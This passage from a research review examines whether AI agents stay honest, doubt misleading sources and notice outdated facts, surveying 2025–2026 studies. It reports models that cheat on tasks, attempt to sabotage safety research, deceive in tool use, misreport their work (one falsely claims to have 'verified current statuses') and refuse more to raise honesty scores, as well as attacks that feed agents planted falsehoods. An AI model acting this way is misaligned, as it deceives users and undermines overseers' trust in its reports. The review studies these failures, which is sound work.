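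Barak and colleagues hope to make confessions more general by adding them to all of a model's RL training. The grader doesn't need the correct answer, so developers can request a confession on any task, and the model is less likely to learn that honesty matters only in safety exercises. But a model that confesses when prompted by a system message may still mislead the user in its main answer, and the confession doesn't help a user who never sees it. OpenAI reports that models sometimes acknowledge in a confession what they hid in the answer.

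### Rewarding honesty in ordinary conversations

A more ambitious approach is to reward honesty in the answers themselves. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI did this for fifteen traits, including truthfulness, expressing uncertainty and openness to correction. They generated realistic conversations in twelve domains, such as medicine, law and engineering, and listed what a good response should do in each. For example, a scientific question might test whether the model separates a study's measurements from its assumptions.

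These conversations made up 5% of one model's RL training data. A comparison model started from the same point and received the same amount of RL, but all of it on ordinary data, so the difference between the two isolates the effect of the trait training fairly well. The researchers also trained a version whose 5% came only from health conversations.

| Training | Test | Evaluations improved | Average gain (percentage points) |
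|---|---|---|---|
| All domains | New conversations of the same kind | All seven traits tested | 20.1 |
| All domains | Independent evaluations | 44 of 53 | 9.1 |
| All domains | The 16 of those 53 that use data from real users | 14 of 16 | 3.6 |
| Health only | Independent evaluations, mainly outside health | 17 of 19 | 11.3 |

Health-only training provides the best evidence of transfer between subjects. A model that practiced good behavior only in health conversations also became less likely to cheat on impossible coding tasks. Its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. Training that excluded health and science still improved results on health questions.

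The 16 evaluations based on real users, which cover deception, cheating, safety and usefulness, matter most for the open world. Trait training raised scores on them by an average of 3.6 points, which implies a gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The gain may have been smaller on real data because misbehavior is rarer there than in tests that try to provoke it, so the comparison model had less room to improve. These evaluations also used recorded data, so they don't show how the model would behave in a live task. Still, the gain on them makes it less likely that the whole improvement came from recognizing artificial tests, although Jagadeesh and colleagues don't rule out some such effect.

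The gains depended on the reward. Trait training significantly improved the model's results on seven of ten representative evaluations. When the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, the model did not improve significantly on any of them.

Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the safety evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% on everyday conversations. An agent that declines a task can't lie about it, so extra refusals can improve an honesty score without making the agent's statements more honest. But on questions that both models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. One of these measured deceptive use of tools, which the training had not covered.

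Jagadeesh and colleagues also told both models to play a bad medical adviser who makes overconfident claims and leaves out important facts, and the trained model's scores fell less. Across five health and mental health evaluations, its average score fell from 0.455 to 0.336, while the ordinary model's fell from 0.395 to 0.144. Both models responded about equally well to a prompt that encouraged careful advice, so the trained model had not simply stopped following instructions.

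There is little evidence that the training strengthened a single honest character. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores on different safety evaluations had an average rank correlation of only 0.107. That is more than chance would produce, but a model's score on one evaluation is a weak predictor of its score on another.

*Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained mid-sized models on their own plausible reasoning, some of it true and some false, and the two kinds usually had nearly identical effects on later behavior. Even training on statements that contradicted a model's existing knowledge led to only slightly more dishonesty on unrelated tasks. If dishonesty spreads this weakly, improvement in one kind of honesty may be weak evidence of improvement in others. Jagadeesh and colleagues' individual tests of deception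 are therefore more informative here than their average over 53 evaluations, many of which measure something else.

### Good behavior that stays in the chat window

Chat training doesn't always carry over to an agent's other work. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) taught a model about ways to cheat on its tasks, then trained it with RL in environments that rewarded cheating. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, the model learned to cheat and, at about the same point, began to misbehave in other ways, including attempts to sabotage safety research. After MacDiarmid and colleagues applied safety training with ordinary chat prompts, the model behaved well in chat but remained misaligned on agentic tasks.

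The copy of GPT-4o that Dubiński and colleagues trained first on flawed code and then on good chat examples shows a similar but much smaller effect. When a prompt resembled the code, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about ten times as often as it did on ordinary questions, but still only 0.41% of the time, so nearly all of the bad behavior was gone even then.

Asking a model to be honest doesn't necessarily help either. In another of their experiments, GPT-4.1 learned to write flawed code while instructed to be malicious. Afterwards, it usually behaved well without any instruction, but prompts such as "You are a direct, honest assistant" led to harmful replies. The same prompts didn't have this effect on the original model.

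These failures seem to conflict with Jagadeesh and colleagues' result, in which training on conversations reduced deceptive tool use. One difference is that MacDiarmid and colleagues and Dubiński and colleagues used chat examples to suppress a bad habit the model had already learned elsewhere. Jagadeesh and colleagues mixed their conversations into the RL itself, using a model that nobody had deliberately taught to cheat first. No study has yet compared the two approaches on the same agent.

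An agent could learn to be dishonest without anyone intending it. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* found that rule-breaking can become frequent during RL even when only a minority of the training tasks reward it. If those tasks involve tools and the honesty training takes place in chat, the agent may learn to be candid in conversation and still misreport its work.

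## Do agents stay skeptical when sources mislead or contradict each other?

An agent can report its own work honestly and still pass on a falsehood it read on a web page. Source-skepticism should prevent this. Most studies measure how skeptical agents are by default, and the few that train skepticism mostly use fixed collections of evidence.

### One false article

For *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four small invented webs, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, and deliberately made 43% of the sites unreliable. The people, laws and companies are fictional, so an agent can't answer from memory. The researchers also dropped any question that GPT-5 got right without searching in at least two of four attempts, which left 587 questions. One is about the maximum fine under an invented law, and at least four independent articles give the correct figure.

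Each agent attempted every question ten times with ordinary search results, and ten more times with one false article about the topic added at the top of its first search results. All the true articles were still available, and the agent could search or read up to 100 times.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary results | Accuracy, false article first | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 28% |
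| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 35% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 14% |

Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, got almost nothing right in either condition.

The false article hardly changed how much the agents searched. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls per question without it and 6.61 with it. The agents also stayed highly confident, so their calibration got much worse. In one typical failure, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and repeated its figure with 90% confidence.

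More searching would not have prevented every error, since GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false answer. By contrast, Yang and colleagues' agents could often weigh the evidence correctly once they had retrieved the original passage.

People using the same search tool got 98% of questions right with ordinary results and 93% with the false article, so the questions were answerable. Shah and Ozgur present the result only as a check of this. The comparison covers only 50 questions from one of the four webs. People also answered each question in both conditions, so someone who had already found the true answer might have recognized the false one.

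The agents failed even though their prompt told them to be skeptical, warned that articles might contain fabrications and asked them to cross-reference. Shah and Ozgur suspect that the agents relied too much on the top result, but never tested the false article in a lower position. We therefore can't separate the effect of its position from the effect of its content, a persuasive falsehood written for that topic.

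All six models are older OpenAI models, and the researchers tried only one plain prompt, with no added verification step. The invented webs are also a sandbox, and their prose may be more uniform than the real web's. Most importantly, nobody had trained these models to be skeptical and compared them with untrained copies, so the results show weak skepticism by default but can't show whether trained skepticism is lost.

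### Newer models

Newer models can still be easy to mislead. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.5. The agents had to find a safe download among copies of real websites, choose the best offer among real listings that included a scam, or pick the code change that fixed a security flaw. Another model, GPT-5, knew the correct solution and sent them suggestions, secretly trying either to help or to mislead them.

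Without advice, the agents succeeded 71% of the time on average. Misleading advice cut this by 40.6 percentage points, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. An agent's success without advice did not reliably predict its success under misleading advice.

The agents could usually tell good advice from bad. When the researchers asked them to rate suggested actions from −1 to 1, the agents rated misleading suggestions −0.47 on average and helpful ones 0.54. Zhang and colleagues found the same gap between recognizing good evidence and using it in Qwen3.8-27B but not in GPT-6 Sol, so not all models have this weakness.

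Robinson and colleagues used only 24 tasks, so their figures for individual models are rough. Their adviser was also harder to resist than most web pages, because it could tailor a new message to each decision.

### Search agents with poor evidence

Agents trained with RL to search may pay little attention to where a page comes from. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) replaced the search tool with a language model that writes one page for each query. They varied, one at a time, whether the page looked trustworthy, whether it was relevant and whether it was true. They tested twelve systems on 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus, a set of much harder research questions.

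When every page appeared to come from a disreputable site, Search-R1 still answered 78–80% of questions correctly and abstained no more often than before. GPT-5 mini became more cautious. With low reasoning effort, its abstention rate rose from 14.0% to 22.5%. With high effort, it used up its 100 searches on 62.7% of questions, up from 32.0%.

The disreputable pages were true, however, so ignoring their appearance did not hurt Search-R1. When the pages were irrelevant, it still tended to answer, and its share of wrong answers rose from 19.5% to 79.2%. False pages on the right topic can be even harder to reject than irrelevant ones. DR-Tulu, an agent trained to write research reports, gave wrong answers 33.8% of the time when every page was irrelevant and 59.1% when every page was false.

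Rousseau and colleagues suggest that narrow RL rewards make agents brittle. Their experiment can't establish this, because the RL agents were small open models and the more cautious systems were versions of GPT-5. They also didn't compare any RL agent with the same model before RL. Yang and colleagues made that comparison for Search-R1 and found that most of its weakness to repeated falsehoods was there before RL.

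A correct answer does not prove that an agent was skeptical, either. When every page was false, GPT-5 mini with medium effort still got 60% of HotpotQA questions right, but the systems got almost none right on BrowseComp-Plus. The systems probably remembered the HotpotQA answers. A test of source-skepticism therefore needs either unfamiliar facts, as in the invented webs, or a check of what the agent can answer without searching.

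### When only the label changes

Some automated fact-checkers give the model a reliability label, such as HIGH or LOW, with each source. Su and colleagues tested how models use these labels on 1,584 claims by swapping HIGH and LOW while keeping the source names and evidence text the same. They think the text should decide the verdict, and the label should affect only the model's confidence and whether it asks for more evidence.

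Confidence and requests for evidence each moved in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons, but the verdict often changed too. Among cases where the model was confident before or after the swap, the verdict changed 4–23% of the time for Qwen3 models and 16–50% of the time for Veri-R1, an existing fact-checker trained with RL.

Su and colleagues then trained Qwen3 models with ordinary RL, which rewarded correct verdicts and citations but not any particular use of the labels. Training had a small and mixed effect on the 4-billion-parameter model, but it made the 8-billion-parameter model's verdicts more sensitive to the labels in all six combinations of dataset and prompt.

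| Change in verdict after the swap, 8B model | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Between "supports" and "refutes" | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| To or from "not enough information" | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| All changes | 10.5% | 15.0% |

The whole increase came from abstentions, while outright reversals became rarer. Whether RL made the model worse depends on whether a less trusted source is a good reason to abstain. Su and colleagues usually count such an abstention as a failure, though they report it separately. Rousseau and colleagues give an agent credit for abstaining when a source looks unreliable, even if its content is true, so an agent that abstains when every source looks disreputable can earn full credit from them and still fail by Su and colleagues' standard.

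Su and colleagues' rule makes sense if labels are often wrong or an attacker can change them. But a source's track record is also evidence, especially when the model has no other way to check the text. Switching from "supports" to "refutes" just because every source has become less trustworthy is harder to defend under either standard.

The model does not seem to have learned the obvious shortcut in its training data, where the evidence refuted every claim with a LOW source. If it had learned "low trust means false", it should have reversed its verdicts more often, but it reversed them less often. Another possible explanation is that the model became more inclined to abstain in general. It answered "not enough information" on 26% of claims after RL, up from 16%, so there were more abstentions that a label could trigger or remove.

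To weaken the link between labels and verdicts, the researchers trained models on each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped, keeping the correct verdict the same. At the 4B model size, this reduced label-driven changes by 7–35% compared with ordinary RL in four of the six settings, without reducing accuracy.

The benefit carried over to an unfamiliar change, in which the researchers removed the labels altogether, and to AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims not used in training. This is evidence of transfer, but the benefit was small. In the main test, the rate was 8.9% after ordinary RL and 7.8% with the remedy, compared with 7.6% for the untrained model, so the remedy mostly just undid the effect of ordinary RL.

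The remedy had no detectable effect on the 8B model. The researchers had to train it with a learning rate a quarter as large, which may have weakened the training. Swapped labels did not reduce reversals at either model size. All the tests used fixed packs of evidence, and a model's requests to search further had no effect.

Stating the rule in the prompt backfired. For the 4B model after ordinary RL, the rate of changed verdicts on AVeriTeC rose from 8.9% to 20.0%, almost entirely through abstentions. The model may have been following the prompt's other advice, which was to ask for more evidence when it had only low-trust sources.

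### Repetition and independent sources

Repetition can override a model's preference for more credible sources. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about fictional people, places and products. The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and preferred either of these to private individuals and social media users. But when the same social media user's table appeared twice, every model preferred it to the government's.

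Repeated text mattered more than the number of sources. The models also sided with two users when each had their own copy of the table. They stayed with the government when a single table listed both users as its sources, even though both versions offered the same support for the claim.

Schuster and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer whether or not a table was repeated. The training examples cited newspapers and private individuals, and the test cited government bodies and social media users. Together with a prompt about credibility, the training reduced the effect of repetition by 78–79%. When a government source conflicted with an unattributed claim, the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. The training therefore carried over to new types of source, although some of the improvement may have come from the prompt.

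The trained model also treated two users with separate tables more like two users named on one table. This is correct if one user copied the other, but two people who learned a fact separately provide more evidence than one, so an agent needs to find out where each source got its information.

Search agents in real use often fail to make sure their sources are independent. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 search records from Tencent's assistant Yuanbao, all with answers that had passed an automatic correctness check. Of these answers, 33.2% cited several web addresses that all traced back to the same origin. A reward based only on correctness would score them the same as answers with independent support.

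The researchers therefore trained a separate model to grade how an answer uses its sources. The grade runs from 1 to 7 and depends on whether the answer cites several independent sources, notices conflicts between them and weighs their authority and age. Training Qwen3-8B with this grade as its only reward raised its average grade from 2.83 to 4.19, as judged by a different model. The share of answers graded at least 5 rose from 19.1% to 40.2%.

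In this experiment, the agent received documents from earlier searches and only wrote the final answer, so it couldn't learn to look for a second origin. The grade also doesn't measure whether the answer is true. When all the documents share one origin, an honest answer can't score above 3, and an agent might raise its score by presenting copies as independent evidence.

### Training on live results

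The closest attempt to train source-skepticism on the real web is WebFilter, from Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Careful Queries, Credible Results*. They trained and tested a 7B model on live Google results. The model learned to use advanced search operators, which can restrict a search to one website or to recent pages. They also instructed it to prefer trusted sites such as Wikipedia.

One part of the reward directly encourages the use of search operators by giving a wrong answer 0.1 instead of 0 if any of the agent's searches used one. In another part, a stronger model judges whether the operators improved the results. With the direct reward, the agent used operators more than 75% of the time, up from less than 10%.

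The two rewards together raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 59.9% to 65.2%, compared with a version trained without them. On Bamboogle, a set of questions outside the training data, accuracy rose from 65.8% to 74.3%. On Natural Questions, accuracy fell from 63.6% to 63.1%.

These gains were on live results, but Dai and colleagues measured only whether the final answers were right. They didn't record how often the agent came across a false page or whether it rejected one. Better-targeted searches could have produced the same gains even if the agent got no better at judging sources.

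Restricting a search to Wikipedia is also a crude form of skepticism. It removes a lot of junk, but it doesn't help when Wikipedia is wrong, and it hides correct pages elsewhere. In one example, the agent rightly dropped the restriction after finding nothing useful. But because the training also used the live web, the study can't show whether skepticism learned in a sandbox would survive there.

### Different kinds of deception

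An agent that resists false statements may still be vulnerable to other kinds of deception. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, tested five older models with Potemkin, which alters what an agent's tools return. In one test, half of the passages the agent retrieved contained misinformation. In the other, the agent explored a network of academic citations that included fake papers leading nowhere, so it could waste time without believing anything false.

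| Model | Wrong verdicts with half the passages false | Runs that entered the fake citations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 55.3% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.2% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76.2% | 96.1% |

Zhan and colleagues conclude that resistance to one attack often increases vulnerability to the other. GPT-4o fits this conclusion best, since it handled false passages better than DeepSeek-V3 but entered the fake citations more often. Llama seems to fit too, but it made a serious attempt to explore the citations in only eight runs, and it entered the fake ones in seven of those.

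Without Llama, the evidence for a trade-off mostly disappears. Claude did best on both tests and Qwen did worst on both. Four models are too few to be sure, but the results fit two partly separate skills better than a trade-off between them. A developer would still need to test both, because GPT-4o followed fake citations more easily than its score with false passages would suggest.

### Too much distrust

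A good test of skepticism has to include sources that deserve trust, because an agent that believed nothing would never fall for a false page but would also be useless. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Correction or Manipulation?*, using users instead of web pages as the sources. They selected questions that each of seven models consistently got right or consistently got wrong. A simulated user then challenged the model's answer, pushing toward a wrong answer if the model had been right and toward the right answer if it had been wrong.

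Let $H$ be the share of justified challenges that the model accepts, and $F$ the share of unjustified ones. The researchers measured how well a model tells them apart with

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve. A model that accepts both kinds of challenge equally often scores 0, however stubborn or compliant it is. One that accepts 84% of justified challenges and 16% of unjustified ones scores about 2.

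GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro scored between 1.5 and 1.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models all scored below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 96–100% of challenges whether or not the user was right. When the user cited a textbook that the model couldn't look up, five of the seven models gave in more readily, and four became worse at telling good challenges from bad.

Basta and colleagues then told three of the models to change an answer only if the change survived re-examination. When users claimed to be experts, this cut Llama's acceptance of wrong challenges from 97% to 11%, but its acceptance of correct challenges also fell, from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna also became more stubborn without getting better at telling correct challenges from wrong ones. Pradhan and Goley saw the same pattern when they asked models to check statistics.

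Whether the instruction helps depends on how often the user is right. If a share $p$ of challenges is justified, Llama responds correctly to $0.99p + 0.03(1-p)$ of them without the instruction and $0.38p + 0.89(1-p)$ with it. The instruction therefore helps only when fewer than about 59% of challenges are justified.

Robinson and colleagues' safeguards have a similar drawback. One was a warning in the prompt that the advice might be manipulative. The other was a program, the "vigilance harness", that queries the model separately about what it would do without advice and how good the suggested action looks. These are the average success rates implied by the changes the researchers report.

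| Advice | No safeguard | Warning | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 30.6% | 48.7% | 67.0% |
| Helpful | 91.1% | 75.5% | 73.9% |

With the harness, the agent performs almost the same whatever the adviser does, and close to the 71.2% it achieves with no adviser at all. It seems to have learned little more than to ignore advice, and the harness's formula suggests why. The program keeps a trust score for the adviser and follows a suggestion that the agent disagrees with only if trust exceeds the agent's usual success rate. If trust starts at one half and the agent gives the suggestion a positive rating $v$, the first update raises trust to

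$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{v^2}{4}$$

An agent that usually succeeds 70% of the time would need to rate the suggestion above 0.89 before following it. When the researchers asked for ratings directly, helpful suggestions received an average rating of only 0.54. Two of the three kinds of task involve a single decision, so the agent couldn't build trust over time in those.

On these averages, the harness raises the agent's overall success rate only if at least 32% of the advice is misleading. If 10% were misleading, the agent would succeed 85% of the time without the harness and 73% with it. But this comparison treats all failures as equally bad. Installing a virus is much worse than missing a bargain, so an agent might reasonably accept a lower success rate to avoid viruses.

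The same arithmetic creates a problem for training, because a sandbox full of false pages could teach an agent to be too suspicious for a web where most pages on a topic are honest. Learning to tell false pages from honest ones would help the agent in both places, but becoming more distrustful in general would help only in the sandbox.

Agents can also wrongly distrust honest sources. Zhan and colleagues reworded claims to sound either cautious, with phrases like "results suggest", or certain. The agents misjudged 14.5% of true claims when the wording was cautious, compared with 6.8% when it was confident. Cautious wording made almost no difference to how well they caught false claims. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 15 true claims per agent, so the doubled error rate comes from a handful of answers. If the difference is real, agents would be less likely to believe a source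 that reports its uncertainty properly.

Models do much better when they have something reliable to check. In another experiment, Basta and colleagues had the models act as customer-support agents who could change an account only for a verified user. A system message showed whether verification had succeeded. Five of the seven models never changed an account without verification, despite claims of authority, cited sources and repeated demands, and they acted on at least 98% of verified requests. One of the five was Llama, which had abandoned almost every correct answer under pressure. Ministral 8B mostly made the opposite error, refusing 50.4% of verified requests. Web pages don't come with such a message, so an agent has to find independent evidence.

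## Do agents notice when their information is out of date?

An honest page can still mislead an agent if the world has changed since someone wrote it. A sandbox with a fixed corpus gives an agent no practice at noticing this. Suppose a fact has a chance $p$ of having changed since the agent learned it, relying on the old version costs the agent $L$, and checking costs $c$, such as one of a limited number of searches. Checking is worthwhile only when

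$$pL > c$$

In the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that Search-R1 trained on, no fact ever changes, so $p$ is zero and checking whether a fact is current never increases the reward. If the answer key is as old as the corpus, training could even teach a model to give outdated answers, because it gets no reward for a newer answer it happens to know.

We might therefore expect search agents to be bad at noticing changes, and many are. But nearly all the studies below measure current default behavior, so they can't show how much of it comes from sandbox training.

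### Requests that don't mention the change

*BlindToChange*, the benchmark in which Phukan and colleagues asked about Tony Hoare, draws on 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from office between February and June 2026. It pairs a direct question about each event with an indirect one that doesn't mention it. For example, Anne Hidalgo stopped being mayor of Paris in March 2026. The direct question is whether she is currently mayor. In the indirect question, a summit organizer needs leaders of major European capitals to sign a pledge on behalf of their cities. Hidalgo would have been an obvious choice before she left office.

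More formally, let $C(q;K)$ be the set of people who qualify for request $q$ when the facts are $K$. The change disqualifies a person $x$ who used to qualify:

$$x \in C(q;K_{\text{old}}) \quad\text{and}\quad x \notin C(q;K_{\text{new}})$$

An agent passes if it doesn't recommend $x$, but it might leave out Hidalgo because it thought of other mayors. To rule this out, the researchers had each model answer every indirect request three times with search switched off, and kept the request only if the model recommended the person every time. A model should therefore almost always fail without searching, so if it drops the person once it can search, it has most likely discovered the change. Of 10,390 candidate requests about deaths, 935 met this condition for Claude Opus 4.7 and 3,092 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers tested each model on up to 200 of the remaining requests of each kind.

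These are the accuracy figures at high reasoning effort, with each model using its provider's own search tool.

| Model | Deaths, direct | Deaths, indirect | Offices, direct | Offices, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 92.0% | 98.5% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 87.5% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100.0% | 72.5% | 99.0% | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% | 69.0% | 96.0% | 85.7% |
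| GLM-5.1 | 98.5% | 64.5% | 91.0% | 74.5% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 86.0% | 34.5% | 89.6% | 72.2% |

The researchers also ran all eight of their models with a shared search tool. Across setups using either this tool or the providers' own, accuracy on direct questions about deaths was at least 96.5% in 13 of 14 high-effort setups. With the providers' own tools, the median drop in accuracy on indirect requests about deaths was 27.5 points at high effort and 40.5 points at low effort.

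The eight models came out between February and May 2026. Phukan and colleagues didn't test newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, which may do better.

### How often the agent looks

The shared tool let the researchers see every search. Its prompt included the current date, the date the model's training data ended, and an instruction to search before answering if a fact might have changed. Even so, Claude Opus 4.7 did not search on 68% of the requests about deaths at low effort and 23% at high effort.

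A model should almost always fail when it doesn't search, so its overall accuracy should be close to the share of requests on which it searches multiplied by its accuracy on those requests. For two of the models, this estimate is very close to the actual accuracy.

| Model and effort | Requests searched | Accuracy when it searched | Product | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, low | 32% | 79% | 25% | 26.5% |
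| Claude Opus 4.7, high | 77% | 78% | 60% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 43.5% | 80.5% | 35% | 35.5% |

Claude's accuracy when searching was measured on requests where it searched at least twice. Higher effort made Claude search more often but no more successfully, so its main problem was failing to search.

On a set of requests given to five models, GPT-5.4 skipped searching 58.5% of the time at low effort and 2.5% at high effort, and its accuracy rose from 26.0% to 90.5%. If it got no requests right without searching, it was right on about 63% of those it searched for at low effort and about 93% at high effort. Searching more often would by itself have raised its accuracy to roughly 61%. The rest of the improvement probably came from searching more thoroughly, since it ran a median of 16 queries per request at high effort.

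Agents noticed departures from office more often than deaths. With the providers' own tools, the median drop from direct to indirect questions about offices was 18.7 points at low effort and 15.0 at high effort. Phukan and colleagues suggest that models check officeholders more readily because offices change hands routinely. The search records fit this explanation, since models in every setup were more likely to search when a request involved an office than when it involved a death. In 13 of 15 setups, models had run no search that could have revealed the death in at least 75% of the failures on deaths.

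The agents seem to act as if $p$ in the inequality above were close to zero for deaths. That is a poor estimate here, because many of the requests ask for veterans of a field, who tend to be old. One of the people the agents recommended, the hot-rod engineer Ed Iskenderian, was 104 when he died. The loss $L$ is also large, because someone who has died can't do what the request asks for, such as curating a car show.

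Searching doesn't always keep agents from relying on outdated information. DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched for whether Iskenderian was alive in 2025, although the prompt had given it the current date in 2026. It found articles about his birthday, told the user it had "verified current statuses", and recommended him. GLM-5.1 retrieved an article headlined with the death of the quarterback Craig Morton and recommended him anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 relied on an undated page from the West Bengal government that still listed Mamata Banerjee as chief minister. A source-skeptical agent would normally be right to trust an official page, but it also needs to check how old the page is.

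*BlindToChange* doesn't measure how often ordinary recommendations go wrong. Every request involves an unstated change, and the filter keeps only those where the model's first idea is out of date. It also has no matching requests about people who are still alive and in office, so an agent that avoided naming anyone elderly would score well on the requests involving deaths without checking anything.

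Phukan and colleagues expect that telling agents to verify everything would help, but this takes a lot of work. An agent that recommends a speaker assumes the speaker is alive without saying so, and it has to notice that assumption before it can check it. It then has to check every candidate, as well as a replacement for each one that fails. It also can't check assumptions it doesn't think of. For example, an agent might confirm that a safari reserve is open and recommend it, unaware that a drought has driven the animals out.

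### Old facts in an agent's own memory

Many agents keep notes from earlier conversations, and these go out of date too. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) built memories from real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020. For example, a memory might hold one statement that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe and a later one that he rides for TotalEnergies. If a user asks which team he rides for now, both statements match the question about equally well. A standard similarity search ranked an outdated statement first for 53% of questions.

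Sorting the two best matches by date is a simple fix that raised the share of questions with the current statement first from 46% to 93%. But for 97% of questions, the top five results still included both the current statement and an outdated version, which can make answers less accurate. Murshed compared two memories that returned the same statement first for every question. One kept every old version, while the other tried to keep only the latest. When the results showed no dates, two language models were 29.5 and 65.6 points more accurate with the second memory.

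Keeping only the latest version of a fact requires recognizing when two notes describe the same fact, which can be hard when they name a person differently. A system that matched exact names put the current fact first for 97% of questions when every note used a person's full name, but for only 17% when later notes used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard.

A smaller experiment tested the effect of a single outdated statement. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replaced lower ones. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when the statements were the current fact and three unrelated ones. When the old version of the fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 errors, the model gave the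 old value.

The benchmark's updates are invented. One sequence says that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, and later that Thomas Kyd did. Beaumarchais is the real author, so the models may have given the old value because they had already learned it, as Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge. This makes the experiment a weak test of whether age alone is the problem. It is still fairly realistic, because when a fact changes after a model's training, the old value is usually the one the model learned.

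Users also rarely announce that an old fact has stopped being true. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 400 scenarios in which they have to infer the change. In one, a user says they cycle to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. Each scenario has three questions. Here, the first asks directly whether the user still cycles to work. The second assumes they do, for instance by requesting a maintenance plan because they ride every day. The third asks for a commuting plan without mentioning cycling or the injury. The table averages results over changes to the same fact and changes to one fact that indirectly affect another, as the broken leg does.

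| System | Asks about the old fact | Assumes the old fact | Mentions neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the ordinary models, at 55.2% overall. These models were given the relevant conversations, so their errors, unlike those of the agents in *BlindToChange*, weren't caused by a failure to search. They did worst when the user asked a question as if the old fact were still true.

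Some of the expected inferences are debatable. In another scenario, the agent is supposed to conclude that a user no longer lives in Portland because they found a bark scorpion in their boot during a spell of dry heat. Human experts reviewed every scenario, but this user could have been on holiday, and asking them might be more sensible than silently updating their address.

Adding a memory system often didn't help. With LightMem, the best existing system that Chao and colleagues tested, the new information appeared in the search results for 77.5% of the questions that assumed the old fact. Even when it did, the agent failed 99% of the time. The problem began at storage, when LightMem found the corresponding old note 60.5% of the time but marked only 3.3% of those notes as needing an update.

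Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMEM, that decides which old notes to keep, replace or retire as soon as new information arrives. It raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The model scored lowest, 37.5%, on questions that mention neither the old fact nor the change, which are probably the most common kind in ordinary use. Every scenario in the benchmark contains a real change, so a system wouldn't lose points for retiring notes that were still correct.

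*Supersede* (2026) is the only one of these studies that trains a model to keep up with changing facts. Fine-tuning a small open model on conversations in which facts get replaced nearly doubled its accuracy on questions it hadn't seen. Neither a larger model nor a larger memory closed the gap. This suggests that agents can learn to keep up with changes if their sandbox contains some. But the unseen questions came from the same benchmark, so the result doesn't show that the skill transfers to the open world.

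### Voting rules that have changed

Election rules are a good test on the live web because they change often and official sources publish the right answers. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models with web search in June 2026, using questions that voters in ten US states might ask. Of the English answers, 6% were outdated, another 6% were wrong in some other way, and 16% were incomplete.

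Some outdated answers could keep people's votes from being counted. Arizona used to give voters five business days after Election Day to fix a signature that officials couldn't match. For the 2026 election, they have five calendar days. Every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the old deadline in at least one answer. A voter who followed it could turn up on Tuesday, November 10, two days after the actual deadline.

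DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest share of outdated answers, at 20%, and in 36 responses it described the current election cycle as 2025. It made the same mistake when it checked whether Iskenderian was alive. Failing to search seems to have mattered here too. Only a third of the answers without citations were complete, and de la Fuente and colleagues think the models probably hadn't searched for those.

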